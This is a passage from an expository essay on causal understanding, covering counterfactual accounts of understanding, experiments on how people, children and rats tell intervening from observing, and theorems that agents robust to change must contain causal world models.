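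This is harder with 207 + 86, because the sum is 293 whatever else we imagine changing, and a person who has only memorised that the sum is necessary can say so every time. What-if questions about this one sum therefore can't separate that person from someone who sees why it is true. We would have to ask about other sums, or about where a faulty calculation goes wrong. Those questions still test how well someone copes with variation, which Hills's abilities also involve, but they are no longer about changes to the same thing. So understanding can't always consist in knowing the effects of interventions, though understanding a fire may.

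Finally, some people seem to understand things they can't put into words. Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding, unlike knowledge, comes with the ability to give one's reasons, but Grimm allows for inarticulate understanding. An experienced electrician might touch a warm socket, go straight to the loose wire and tighten it, but be unable to explain why. Peter Lipton suggested that people can learn how the planets move by playing with a mechanical model of the solar system, even if they can't describe what they have learned.

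These cases count against "say" more than against "how things would have been different". The electrician can show what he knows by acting differently when circumstances change. If he would also take the socket apart when the sun had warmed the wall, he has only learned to respond to warmth. If he would leave it alone then, and look elsewhere when the current was flowing through a different wire, his actions show that he knows how things would have been different, even if he can't say it.

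### Which questions, and how well answered?

If understanding a fire largely consists of being able to give such answers, it should come in degrees, and we do talk as if it does. Wei gives the example of a child who says the earth goes round the sun because the sun's gravity keeps it there. This may count as understanding in a classroom, but it wouldn't in an astrophysics seminar. The child understands the same amount in both places, but the seminar has a higher standard. Khalifa describes a scale from minimal understanding, through that of ordinary people and scientists, to an ideal that nobody reaches.

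We can't place people on the scale by counting how many questions they can answer. The boy can easily give any number of answers, such as that the house would still have burned down if the door had been blue or the dog had had another name. But he can't say what would have happened under the changes that would have mattered, or that someone might reasonably have expected to matter, such as a new circuit breaker.

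Accuracy is separate from range. Suppose the wood chars only if the connection gives off more than 20 watts, and a neighbour thinks the heat is proportional to the current, when it is actually proportional to the current squared.

| Current | Neighbour's estimate | Actual heat | Does the neighbour get the fire right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 amps | 50 watts | 50 watts | Yes |
| 5 amps | 25 watts | 12.5 watts | No |
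| 2.5 amps | 12.5 watts | 3.1 watts | Yes |

The neighbour has the wrong formula, but she knows that less current means less heat and is right about two of the three settings, so she understands the fire better than the boy does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports that Catherine Elgin makes a similar point about the history of astronomy. Copernicus wrongly thought that the earth moves round the sun in a circle. Kepler improved on this with an ellipse, but Copernicus already understood the planets better than astronomers who put the earth at the centre. An account that required complete accuracy would deny that Copernicus or Kepler understood anything about the planets.

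Wei develops a formal logic for stating that one person understands better than another why something is so. It uses numbered levels, each with a stricter standard than the one below, though Wei calls the numbers an idealisation. The logic doesn't define what makes a standard stricter, which might be how specific an explanation is or how well it holds up under counterfactual changes.

Real people can be hard to rank by how well they understand something, even when we know exactly which what-if questions they can answer. An electrician may be able to say what would have happened with any heater and any wire, but not how the fire spread from the living room to the roof. A firefighter may know that a closed door would have kept the fire in one room, but not why the breaker failed to trip. The electrician understands better why the fire started, and the firefighter understands better why it destroyed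 the whole house.

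## Do people and animals tell intervening from observing?

Rats can show what they know about causes only through their behavior, and the same is partly true of young children. Psychologists can ask adults directly, for example, whether a raised hormone level means the same thing when a doctor observes it as when a doctor causes it.

### Twenty chimpanzees

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, gave 48 students at the University of Göttingen one of two stories about three made-up substances in the blood of chimpanzees. The stories differed in the same way as the two towns with identical weather logs. Half the students read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, just as air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. The others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan, so sonin was like the needle wired to the cloud-seeding machine.

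All the students then studied the same list of 20 chimpanzees. Eight had raised levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had a mixture. Finally, the students imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised xanthan. In some questions a doctor had examined the animals and found their sonin raised or normal. In others the doctor had raised or lowered it with an injection. The table gives the average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets:

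| | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds sonin raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Doctor raises sonin | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Doctor finds sonin normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Doctor lowers sonin | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

In the first story, sonin and xanthan are effects of pixin, and each is raised in 90% of chimpanzees with raised pixin and 10% of the others. If a chimpanzee has raised sonin, the chance that its pixin is also raised is 0.9, so the chance of raised xanthan is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 in 20. Injecting sonin does not affect pixin, which is raised in half of all chimpanzees, so the chance of raised xanthan after an injection is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 10 in 20.

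The students came close to this although they had never seen anyone inject a chimpanzee. Some psychologists had suggested that people learn to predict and to control separately. On that view, we could learn that a barometer's needle predicts storms by watching it, but we would have to push the needle to learn that this doesn't affect the weather. These students, however, had only observations to learn from. They also didn't just assume that an injection would follow the pattern in the list, since they gave different answers in the two stories. In later experiments, students also took account of how common the cause was and how strongly it worked.

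Students did worse when the doctor lowered sonin. In the first story this should make no difference to xanthan, but the average estimate was 6.3 instead of 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer think students found it hard to imagine the effect of lowering a level that is already normal. Estimates also varied widely. For raising sonin in the first story, the standard deviation was almost 6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so many students were far from 10.

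The students also had a drawing of the arrows in front of them, and working out the arrows without one is harder. In experiments by Steyvers and others, people learned a little about causal structure by watching and rather more when they could intervene, but they were still far from ideal.

### Do people treat their own choices as interventions?

*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, by Hagmayer and Sloman, reports four experiments. In the first two, people based their choices on the causal structure of a situation, not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they drew similar conclusions from a choice and from an intervention. People who reason this way would follow causal decision theory's advice not to buy Cartwright's insurance policy as a way to live longer.

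Hagmayer and Sloman mention self-deception as an exception to this reasoning. The best-known case is an experiment that George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published in 1984. Students held an arm in painfully cold water, then exercised and repeated the test. In between, some were told that people with a healthy type of heart can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others were told the reverse. Most students changed how long they lasted in the direction that meant a healthy heart, though doing so couldn't change the type of heart they had. Few admitted that they had tried to. If they didn't realise they were choosing, they may have taken the result as an observation about themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people confuse intervening with observing when they know they are choosing.

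### The blicket detector

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel built a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. In *Detecting blickets* (2000), children aged two to four saw one of these objects set off the machine and heard that it was a "blicket". They then saw which other objects set it off and had to say which were blickets. Even the youngest sometimes went by what an object did rather than its colour or shape. In another task, children rarely called an object a blicket if it was merely nearby when the machine lit up.

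A 2001 study by Gopnik, Sobel and two colleagues separated causes from correlations more carefully. Three- and four-year-olds saw block A set off the machine alone, then block B fail to do so alone, and then the two blocks set it off together twice. The machine therefore lit up two of the three times B was on it. In a comparison condition, B was always tested alone and also set off the machine two times out of three. Children usually called B a blicket in the comparison condition, but not when A could have caused the music. Other children, asked to stop the machine, tended to remove only the block that was making it go.

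This doesn't yet show that children distinguish seeing from doing, because a simple learning rule could also lead them to choose A. A later experiment with puppets is closer to the example of the two coins. Four-year-olds watched two puppets that always moved together and learned that one of them, the special one, made the other move, but they could not tell which one by watching. Then the experimenter visibly moved one puppet by hand, and the other stayed still. Most children concluded that the one that stayed still was special. To get this right, they had to treat the movement by hand differently from the earlier ones, because it did not depend on what usually moved the puppet.

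In their review, *Mechanisms of theory formation in young children*, Gopnik and Schulz argue that children have what they need to learn causal structure, much as causal graphs allow. The experiments support this for machines that a helpful adult demonstrated, with two or three parts that either work or don't. They don't show that a four-year-old could correctly interpret the kidney stone figures.

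### Rats that make their own tone

If you press your own doorbell, the chime isn't evidence that you have a visitor. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) uses this comparison to explain a well-known rat experiment from *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006).

The experiment started with 32 rats. Over six days, they sometimes got a light followed by a tone and sometimes a light followed by sugar water. They also heard a noise that always came together with sugar water. If a rat thinks the light causes both the tone and the sugar water, the light is like air pressure, the tone like the needle and the sugar water like the storm.

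Then the researchers put a lever in each cage for the first time. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, which a rat in the next cage also heard, whatever it was doing. Rats that had produced the tone themselves poked their noses into the feeder to look for sugar water less often than rats that only heard it. For the noise, which had come directly with the sugar water, it made no difference which rat produced it. These results come from 23 rats, as the researchers excluded five that hadn't learned enough and lost the data of four more when equipment failed.

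In a second experiment with 40 rats, some had the same kind of training as before and others learned a chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar water. A rat that learned the chain should still expect sugar water when it makes the tone itself, as in the town with the cloud-seeding machine. Making the tone reduced nose pokes after the first kind of training but not after the chain, though this difference appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended. While the tone was playing, making it reduced nose pokes after either kind of training. The rats that learned the chain also poked less than the others when they only heard the tone, and the researchers didn't know why.

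Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, offered the simpler explanation that a rat busy with a lever is less likely to put its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered this and replied that rats that pressed the lever for the noise had no trouble visiting the feeder afterwards, but a programming error had lost their record of lever presses in the second experiment. When Dwyer and colleagues repeated both experiments, they found that lever pressing was high where feeder visits were low, and low where visits were high.

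Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, tested the causal explanation in three more experiments. Pressing a new lever reduced visits to the feeder just as much in rats that had learned a chain as in rats trained with one signal before both tone and food. The effect disappeared once rats were familiar with the lever as a source of the tone, although this should have made the lever a better explanation of the tone. In the last experiment, the alternative cause was another signal, so the rats had nothing to press. Rats given the second kind of training visited the feeder *more* when this other signal accounted for the tone, the opposite of what the doorbell reasoning implies.

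Bowers and Timberlake repeated the main experiment with 20 rats and measured their behaviour continuously. They reproduced the original effect, but neither explanation fitted the details. The rats that made the tone had already been visiting the feeder unusually often in the seconds before they touched the lever, which a change in what they expected from the tone can't explain. Interference from the lever could explain the later drop only if it delayed a rat by about 14 seconds in reaching a feeder 5 cm away. They propose instead that hungry rats search for food and then grab and bite at small objects, as they would with a cricket. A rat touches the lever at a particular point in this sequence, so it behaves differently from a rat that hears the tone at a random moment. Rats whose lever did nothing showed much the same sequence around the moment they touched it.

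Several laboratories have found that rats respond less to a tone they make themselves, but this is now weak evidence that rats reason about causes. Rats may still be sensitive to what their actions bring about. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats could press a lever to make a harmless sound. They pressed it less after the sound had come to signal something unpleasant, but not if the unpleasant thing had since lost its effect on them. This suggests that they were avoiding a consequence, though they may have worked it out through ordinary associations.

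### Imagining the table without the ball

A person can also ask what would have happened in a case that is over. Gerstenberg's counterfactual simulation model describes how people might do this when they judge what caused what. In Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, the main example is a short film in which ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. Did A cause B to go through? According to the model, people answer in these steps:

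1. They register what happened, using a mental model of how balls move and collide.
2. They remove ball A from the scene in their minds and keep everything else the same.
3. They simulate where B would have gone. Since nobody can do this exactly, the model adds small random changes to B's movement from the moment the imagined scene departs from the real one.
4. They repeat the simulation. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, they are 75% sure that A caused it to go through.

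The second step is an intervention on the mental model. The whole procedure resembles the three steps used for the patient who took the treatment and died.

To test this, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 18 films to two groups. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through the gate, and the other judged whether B would have missed without A. The average answers for each film were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96). A rival theory holds that people judge causes directly from the forces in a collision, without imagining any alternative. So the researchers made pairs of films in which the balls collided in exactly the same way but B would have ended up somewhere else without A. In one pair, A knocked B away from the gate, but in one of the films something would have blocked B anyway. People said A had prevented B from going through only in the film where nothing else would have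 blocked it.

Eye movements give more direct evidence. Whether people were asked about causes or about what would have happened, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision went to the path B would have taken without A. When they only had to judge whether B went through the middle of the gate, 8% did. People who look ahead before the collision are predicting where B will go, which isn't yet a counterfactual, but they do it mainly when they will need to know where B would have gone without A.

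Imagining what would have happened without a ball doesn't explain every judgment. Suppose A hits B, which was at rest, and B knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. People say that E would have gone through without B, since A would have hit E instead, but they still hold B partly responsible. The model therefore also checks whether a slight change to B's position would have changed exactly how E went in. This second test also helps explain the reverse case, in which B only prevents something that would have stopped E. People agree that E would have missed the gate without B, but they give B little credit.

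### How much of the real case do people keep?

It is harder to tell what to hold fixed in everyday cases than with billiard balls. Suppose someone cooks bacon, the smoke alarm goes off and the neighbours are annoyed. How likely is it that they would have been annoyed if the alarm hadn't gone off? In an example from *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), there is a 20% chance on any day that the neighbours are annoyed for some other reason. Knowing that they were annoyed today raises the chance that such a reason was present to 27%. Someone who keeps everything they have inferred about today should answer 27%, and someone who ignores today should answer 20%. Lucas and Kemp (2015) proposed that people answer somewhere in between, as if some of today's circumstances could easily have been different.

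Rehder and colleagues compared Lucas and Kemp's proposal with two new ones, in which people start from the real case and imagine a limited number of random changes to it. They taught 47 New York University students how four hormones in mice affect each other, described five mice, and collected 56 judgments from each student. A model that left out the facts about the particular mouse fitted the answers worst, so most students used what they knew about it. Lucas and Kemp's proposal and one of the new ones fitted about equally well, and one or the other best fitted the answers of about 70% of students. But no model reproduced the full range of answers.

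The questions were about what would have been likely if someone had *observed* that a hormone was absent, so a student could reasonably infer that its cause had been absent too. The study therefore shows how people use the facts of a case, but not whether they remove the link between a variable and its usual causes when they imagine intervening on it.

### How does a zip work?

The students in this study had to answer 11 questions about the hormones correctly before they could begin. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells us what causes what or checks that we have learned it, and we tend to think we know more about it than we do.

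Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. Participants then explained step by step how some of these worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell as they discovered how little they could explain. Ratings fell less for knowledge of facts such as capital cities, and hardly at all for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the result.

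Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for what they already know. Someone looking at a toilet with the lid off can see that the float rises with the water and closes the valve. They may be able to repair it, so a poor written explanation doesn't prove that they know nothing useful. *The Blicket Within* cites the same study as evidence that people use knowledge of mechanisms that they can't fully put into words.

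But sometimes people do lack the knowledge. In 2006, Rebecca Lawson asked people to complete a simple drawing of a bicycle or to pick the correct one from several. They had seen thousands of bicycles, and many could ride one, but many still chose bicycles that could not work. Some of these had a chain around both wheels, which would make steering impossible.

People also have this illusion about political policies. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain how policies such as a flat tax would work became less sure that they understood them and took less extreme positions. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the study in 2021 with three samples of 300 to about 400 people each. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Meyers and colleagues found in 2023 that trying to explain one thing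 also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. The lower ratings may therefore partly reflect a general loss of confidence, and not only the discovery of a particular gap.

These results are compatible with the students' success on the chimpanzee task, because those students were given a causal graph and knew how an injection changes it. A person thinking about a zip or a flat tax has to work out the graph themselves. Knowing that changing an effect leaves its cause unchanged doesn't help them find out which is the cause and which is the effect.

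### What did the policy do?

The effects of public policy are especially hard to judge because nobody can see what would have happened without it. In *Calculated Comparisons*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) tested how people work this out, in two studies with 480 participants in total. In the first, people read that a new virus was spreading in five places. Only Hawaii introduced "Policy A", and its cases began to fall at once. One version of the graph they were shown had cases still rising in Oregon and California but falling without any policy on two other islands, Hokkaido in Japan and Te Waipounamu in New Zealand.

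Everyone saw what happened in all five places. But some read that scientists expected the virus to behave alike across the United States, and others that they expected it to behave alike on islands. If Hawaii is like California, its cases would have kept rising, so the policy seems to have worked. If it is like Hokkaido, they would have fallen anyway. The two groups' judgments of the policy moved in opposite directions, although they agreed about everything that had actually happened. (The researchers swapped the labels for some participants to make sure that it didn't depend on the places themselves.)

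These participants looked for a comparison, as a scientist would, so the result doesn't show a failure of reasoning. If they had gone only by the fall in cases after the policy, they would have credited the policy in both conditions. But the participants could not check which comparison was right, so they depended on whoever supplied it. In the second study, participants who had to persuade others to support or reject a policy systematically showed them the places that suited their side.

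## Must an agent that copes with change have a causal model?

The experiments with rats were hard to interpret because a routine for finding food could explain much of what the rats did. But a routine works only while conditions stay roughly the same. If an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, kept choosing well however people rearranged its surroundings, it would seem to have to know what causes what. Researchers have tried to prove this as a theorem.

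### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps some outcome close to a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature. People often cite the paper as proof that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it shows only that one of the best possible regulators always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. Suppose the plants in a greenhouse do best with the heater on full all winter. A heater stuck on full then fits this description, because it does the same thing in every state, but nobody would say it has a model of the greenhouse.

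A thermostat might follow the rule "on below 18 degrees, off above", but this rule doesn't specify what turning the furnace on does. If an electrician wired the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would follow the same rule and make a cold room colder. To do well after such a change, an agent would need to know more than which action has gone with which state.

### What good choices give away

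Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, ask what an agent has to know if it is to do well after many different changes. They measure how well it does by its regret, which is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible one:

δ = E<sub>best</sub>[U] − E<sub>agent</sub>[U]

Here U is the payoff and E means the average. The changes are interventions on the agent's surroundings, such as fixing a variable at one value, swapping its values, or moving every object two metres to the left. A change can also be a mixture, with one of these interventions made in 30% of cases and another in the rest. The agent is told what the change is and has to choose well without practice.

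If an agent has no regret under any change of this kind, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that affects its payoff, including variables the agent never sees. If it has a little regret, its choices determine an approximate model, and for small regrets the errors are at most proportional to the regret. Conversely, anyone with a roughly correct causal model can use it to work out choices with little regret.

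Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so a symptom may no longer mean what it did on the old ward. To assess these patients well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

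### How a bet reveals a cause

The fair coin X and the machine Y that copies it, with errors 20% of the time, can illustrate the proof. If X is set to 0 by hand, Y equals 1 with probability 0.2, and if X is set to 1, Y equals 1 with probability 0.8. An experimenter doesn't know these probabilities and can't see the coin or the machine. She can only offer a bet to an agent that always bets as well as possible, tell it what she is doing to X and Y, and see whether it accepts. The bet pays +1 if Y = 1 and −1 if not, and declining pays nothing.

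First she sets X to 0. The bet is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent declines, and she learns only that the probability is not above 0.5. To measure it, she makes the bet more attractive. She forces Y to 1 in some share of the rounds, chosen at random, and sets X to 0 in the rest. The agent knows the share but not which kind of round it is in.

| Share of rounds with Y forced to 1 | Probability that Y = 1 | Average value of the bet | Does the agent bet? |
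|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | −0.60 | No |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.28 | No |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0 | Either way |
| 60% | 0.68 | +0.36 | Yes |

The agent starts betting at 37.5%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The experimenter can do this sum backwards. If p is the probability she wants to know, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

Next she sets X to 1, and the agent accepts the bet. This time she makes it less attractive by forcing Y to 0 in some rounds. The agent stops betting when she does this in 37.5% of them, so she infers that the probability that Y = 1 without her forcing is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Changing X from 0 to 1 therefore raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8.

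If X had been the copy, setting X would have left the probability of Y at 0.5 both times. The agent would have been indifferent to betting until she started forcing Y one way or the other. So she can learn from the agent's choices whether X affects Y, which she could not have learned from any record of the two coins.

She can also trace causes further back. Suppose a lever affects Y only through X, and she learns from the agent's switching point that Y is 1 with probability 0.74 when the lever is up. She already knows that Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0, so she can infer that X is 1 in 90% of the cases where the lever is up (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). The full proof works back from the payoff in this way through everything that influences it.

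Real agents make mistakes. If this agent's regret is never more than 0.05, it may choose wrongly whenever the bet is worth between −0.05 and +0.05. With X set to 0, it could switch at any point between about 34% and 41%, and the experimenter's estimate of p would be between 0.16 and 0.24. If the regret can be as large as 0.1, the estimate could be between 0.11 and 0.27. An agent whose regret can be as large as 1 might decline every bet, and the experimenter would then learn nothing about p.

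An agent can also miss weak causes. If X changed the probability of its effect only from 0.49 to 0.51, an agent could ignore X and lose very little.

### What the proof assumes

The bettor can't affect Y by betting. Richens and Everitt assume the same of every decision they consider, so their theorems cover classifying an X-ray but not driving a car. They also assume that no single choice is best in every situation, which excludes cases like the stuck heater.

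The result holds for almost all environments, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions include environments where a variable changes the spread of the payoff without changing its average. An agent that cares only about the average can safely ignore such a variable.

Telling the agent about every change makes its task easier, since it could always ignore what it was told. An agent that has to notice changes by itself needs all the knowledge that the easier task requires, so assuming that the agent is told doesn't weaken the argument, even though it may seem unrealistic.

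A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent gets no practice after the change. We would ordinarily say that an animal copes with change if it tries one lever after another until one works. But the animal may have had no causal model when the change came, and the theorem doesn't imply that it did.

A sceptic could also say that the result is close to trivial. An agent that chooses perfectly under every intervention has in effect answered every question about interventions, so it is unsurprising that we can recover the answers. Richens and Everitt reply that the agent answers only one kind of question, what to do about a single payoff, so it is surprising that its choices also reveal how hidden variables affect one another. I think the reply succeeds, but the sceptic is right that the theorem assumes a very competent agent.

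The theorem is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because choices that are good under interventions carry information that observations lack. It doesn't explain how an agent could come to make such good choices. In fact, it implies that no training method can guarantee good choices after every such change if the training data and assumptions don't determine the directions of the causal arrows.

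### Actions that change the world

Most agents do affect their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that an agent that adapts to changes must have learned the causal model in this case too. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an AI that controls a garden sprinkler. The AI earns a reward if the grass is wet but incurs a penalty for using the sprinkler. It observes the month, which affects how likely rain is.

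The workshop paper's method for recovering the model requires the experimenter to know a good deal already, including how the variables that the agent directly affects depend on their causes. In the garden example, she would have to know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. She could then work out from the agent's choices how likely rain is in each month. In the workshop version, at least, she doesn't learn from the agent what its own action does.

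Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. They define a world model as the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. If actions count as interventions, such a model predicts what each action would bring about.

Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pulls its handle. We give the robot a choice of two goals, and it commits to one with its first move. Both goals involve pulling the handle 100 times. The first is met if the door opens at most 20 times, and the second if it opens more than 20 times. A competent robot picks the second. If we raise the number from 20, the robot will switch to the first goal at around 70, which tells us roughly how often the door opens.

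The error in a probability P that we recover in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. In this formula δ is a failure rate, and the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But if the door opened only 1% of the time, the error could be as large as 0.015, so a robot this competent might not know that the door ever opens.

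The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage, such as a robot breaking the handle off. Its standard of competence matters less in practice. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of that standard, and the models improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. To open the door on the next move, a robot only has to know whether pulling or pushing is more likely to work, not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Even if its choices are perfect, they don't usefully narrow down any of the probabilities.

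The agent that bet on Y also made only one move at a time. The experimenter could infer probabilities from its choices because mixing in forced rounds in known proportions gave a scale to measure them against. With the robot, repeated attempts provide that scale.

A robot that can reliably reach varied goals that take many steps must have the information that a model of its world contains, even if nobody designed it to have one. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots can do without internal models because the world is its own best model, and they can look at it. This may be true of a robot that only reacts to what is in front of it.

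### Chance, poor eyesight and memory

The 2025 theorem about goals assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. Several papers from 2026 drop these assumptions.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests, and lets it choose at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time, and the agent succeeds 97% as often as it would by always picking that side. It must then pick the worse side 4% of the time (0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.776, which is 97% of 0.8). So an agent can't do well by guessing, except on bets that are close to even, where picking the worse side barely lowers its success rate.

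Nayebi also shows that these tests recover answers to intervention questions but not, in general, to counterfactual ones. As with the treatment that might reverse every patient's outcome, knowing how often the door opens when the robot pulls or pushes doesn't tell us whether a push would have opened a door that stayed shut when the robot pulled. (The problem disappears if each action has only one possible result.)

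The proofs are harder when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. An agent that always picks the likelier side of a bet may be treating a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike. To find out what probability it assigns to an event, we can offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. If the agent chooses well every time, it will switch between the two when their chances are equal.

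*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent's first move can reveal what it knows about its environment, even if it acts at random afterwards. Suppose a robot's camera shows the same grey image wherever it is, and we ask the robot to choose between having the door open at most 70 times in 100 pulls and having it open more than 70 times. After its first move, the robot can do no better than wander at random, pulling and pushing. Given unlimited time, it will pull the handle 100 times, and it may reach its goal without knowing it. Only the first move reflects any knowledge of the door, but if the robot makes that move well for every such goal, we can recover the probability that a pull opens the door.

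Cifuentes notes that the theorem fails if we state goals in terms of what the robot can observe. A robot that always sees the same grey image can then choose perfectly without knowing anything about the door. The theorem may also fail if the robot has to hurry. So what an agent must know depends on the goals we set it, and it is odd to test its knowledge with a goal it can't tell it has met.

Agents that don't know what has changed need memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose it arrives during a drought in one of the two towns with identical weather logs. The agent should push the barometer's needle down if the barometer is wired to the cloud-seeding machine, but otherwise pushing it is wasted effort. To do well in both towns, the agent must already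 remember something that distinguishes them, such as what happened the last time someone pushed the needle.

The agent doesn't have to remember every difference between the towns, because it can confuse two environments that call for the same actions and still do well. To show that its memory contains enough to predict the results of its actions, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that it can also judge how well each action would serve a range of extra goals chosen to test such predictions.

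*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) starts by giving the agent a causal model. The agent then tracks the probability of each state and the probability that each kind of change has occurred, and uses both to plan.

### Does the agent understand?

Richens and Everitt argue, under the heading "No competence without understanding", that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. This sense is narrower than the one philosophers dispute. The theorem shows that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, contains the same information as a causal model. It doesn't show that the agent can use this information for anything else.

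For example, someone could write the bettor's choices on two cards. One reads "If X is set to 0, bet if Y is forced to 1 in more than 37.5% of rounds", and the other gives the rule for X set to 1. A person who followed the cards would bet perfectly in those rounds, and the experimenter could work out both probabilities from the choices. But the person might not know that X affects Y. This is the lookup-table objection again, and the theorem can't resolve it because it covers only what the agent chooses.

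The experimenter also brings her own knowledge of the payoffs, the list of variables and the algebra. We wouldn't say that a long table of tides understands the moon just because an astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from it.

Suppose the bet now pays +3 if Y = 1 and −1 if not, so it is worth taking when the probability that Y = 1 is above 0.25. With X set to 0, the agent should bet once the experimenter forces Y to 1 in more than 6.25% of rounds, because 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.2 = 0.25. Someone who knows that Y = 1 has probability 0.2 in the other rounds can work this out at once, but someone who only follows the cards cannot. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to choose well for any payoff that depends on the variables in it. An agent that handles new payoffs immediately is therefore using the information much as someone who understands would, whereas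 one that has to learn each payoff from scratch may have only the cards.

The memory theorems show a little more about what goes on inside an agent. If two histories call for different bets, a successful agent must be in different internal states after them. But this too is a weak condition, because it requires the agent only to distinguish certain cases, not to represent one thing as the cause of another.

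Like the table for the house fire, cards stop being practical when there are many variables. Whatever such an agent used instead could reasonably be called a model, although the proof doesn't establish its form.

People might also gain understanding from an agent that understands nothing itself. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a 2022 study, did not improve scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. They suggest that if a system could control something complicated under enough different conditions, scientists could extract a causal model from its choices and study it.

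### Does any real agent meet the conditions?

No known agent meets the conditions of the theorem about changes, if we take them literally. The theorem requires an agent to choose well under interventions on every relevant variable, mixed in every proportion. Even an excellent doctor would fail this requirement, because she would do badly on some wards.

But an agent can know something about causes without fully meeting the conditions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change must still have learned part of the causal model. In the betting example, an agent that handles changes to X and Y but not to the lever must know how X affects Y, but may know nothing about the lever. So we can look at which changes a particular agent has coped with and credit it with the causal knowledge they require, which would be very little for the rats.

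One good choice after a change is weak evidence that an agent has a causal model. A thermostat still works when someone opens a window, because its old rule happens to suit the new conditions. The proofs depend on knowing exactly where the agent's choices switch as conditions vary, and few tests of real agents vary conditions that systematically.

### Giving agents the graph

If an agent needs causal knowledge, we might expect it to do better when given the right causal graph. Song and Cai (2027) tested this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, using agents that choose actions with a language model. In their example, a shop's agent has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment. The agent may predict this sequence accurately and still be wrong about what will happen if it changes the payment itself.

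In a simulation with a hidden confounder, one model had learned from observed sequences and another knew the true causal structure. With no confounding, both had an average squared error of about 0.04. With strong confounding, the first model's error rose to about 16, while the second's stayed at about 0.04.

The difference was smaller when agents had to complete tasks. The household tasks took place in a simulated home, and the retail and airline tasks involved serving customers:

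| What the agent had to go on | Household tasks completed | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| A model of observed sequences | 37% | 33% | 33% |
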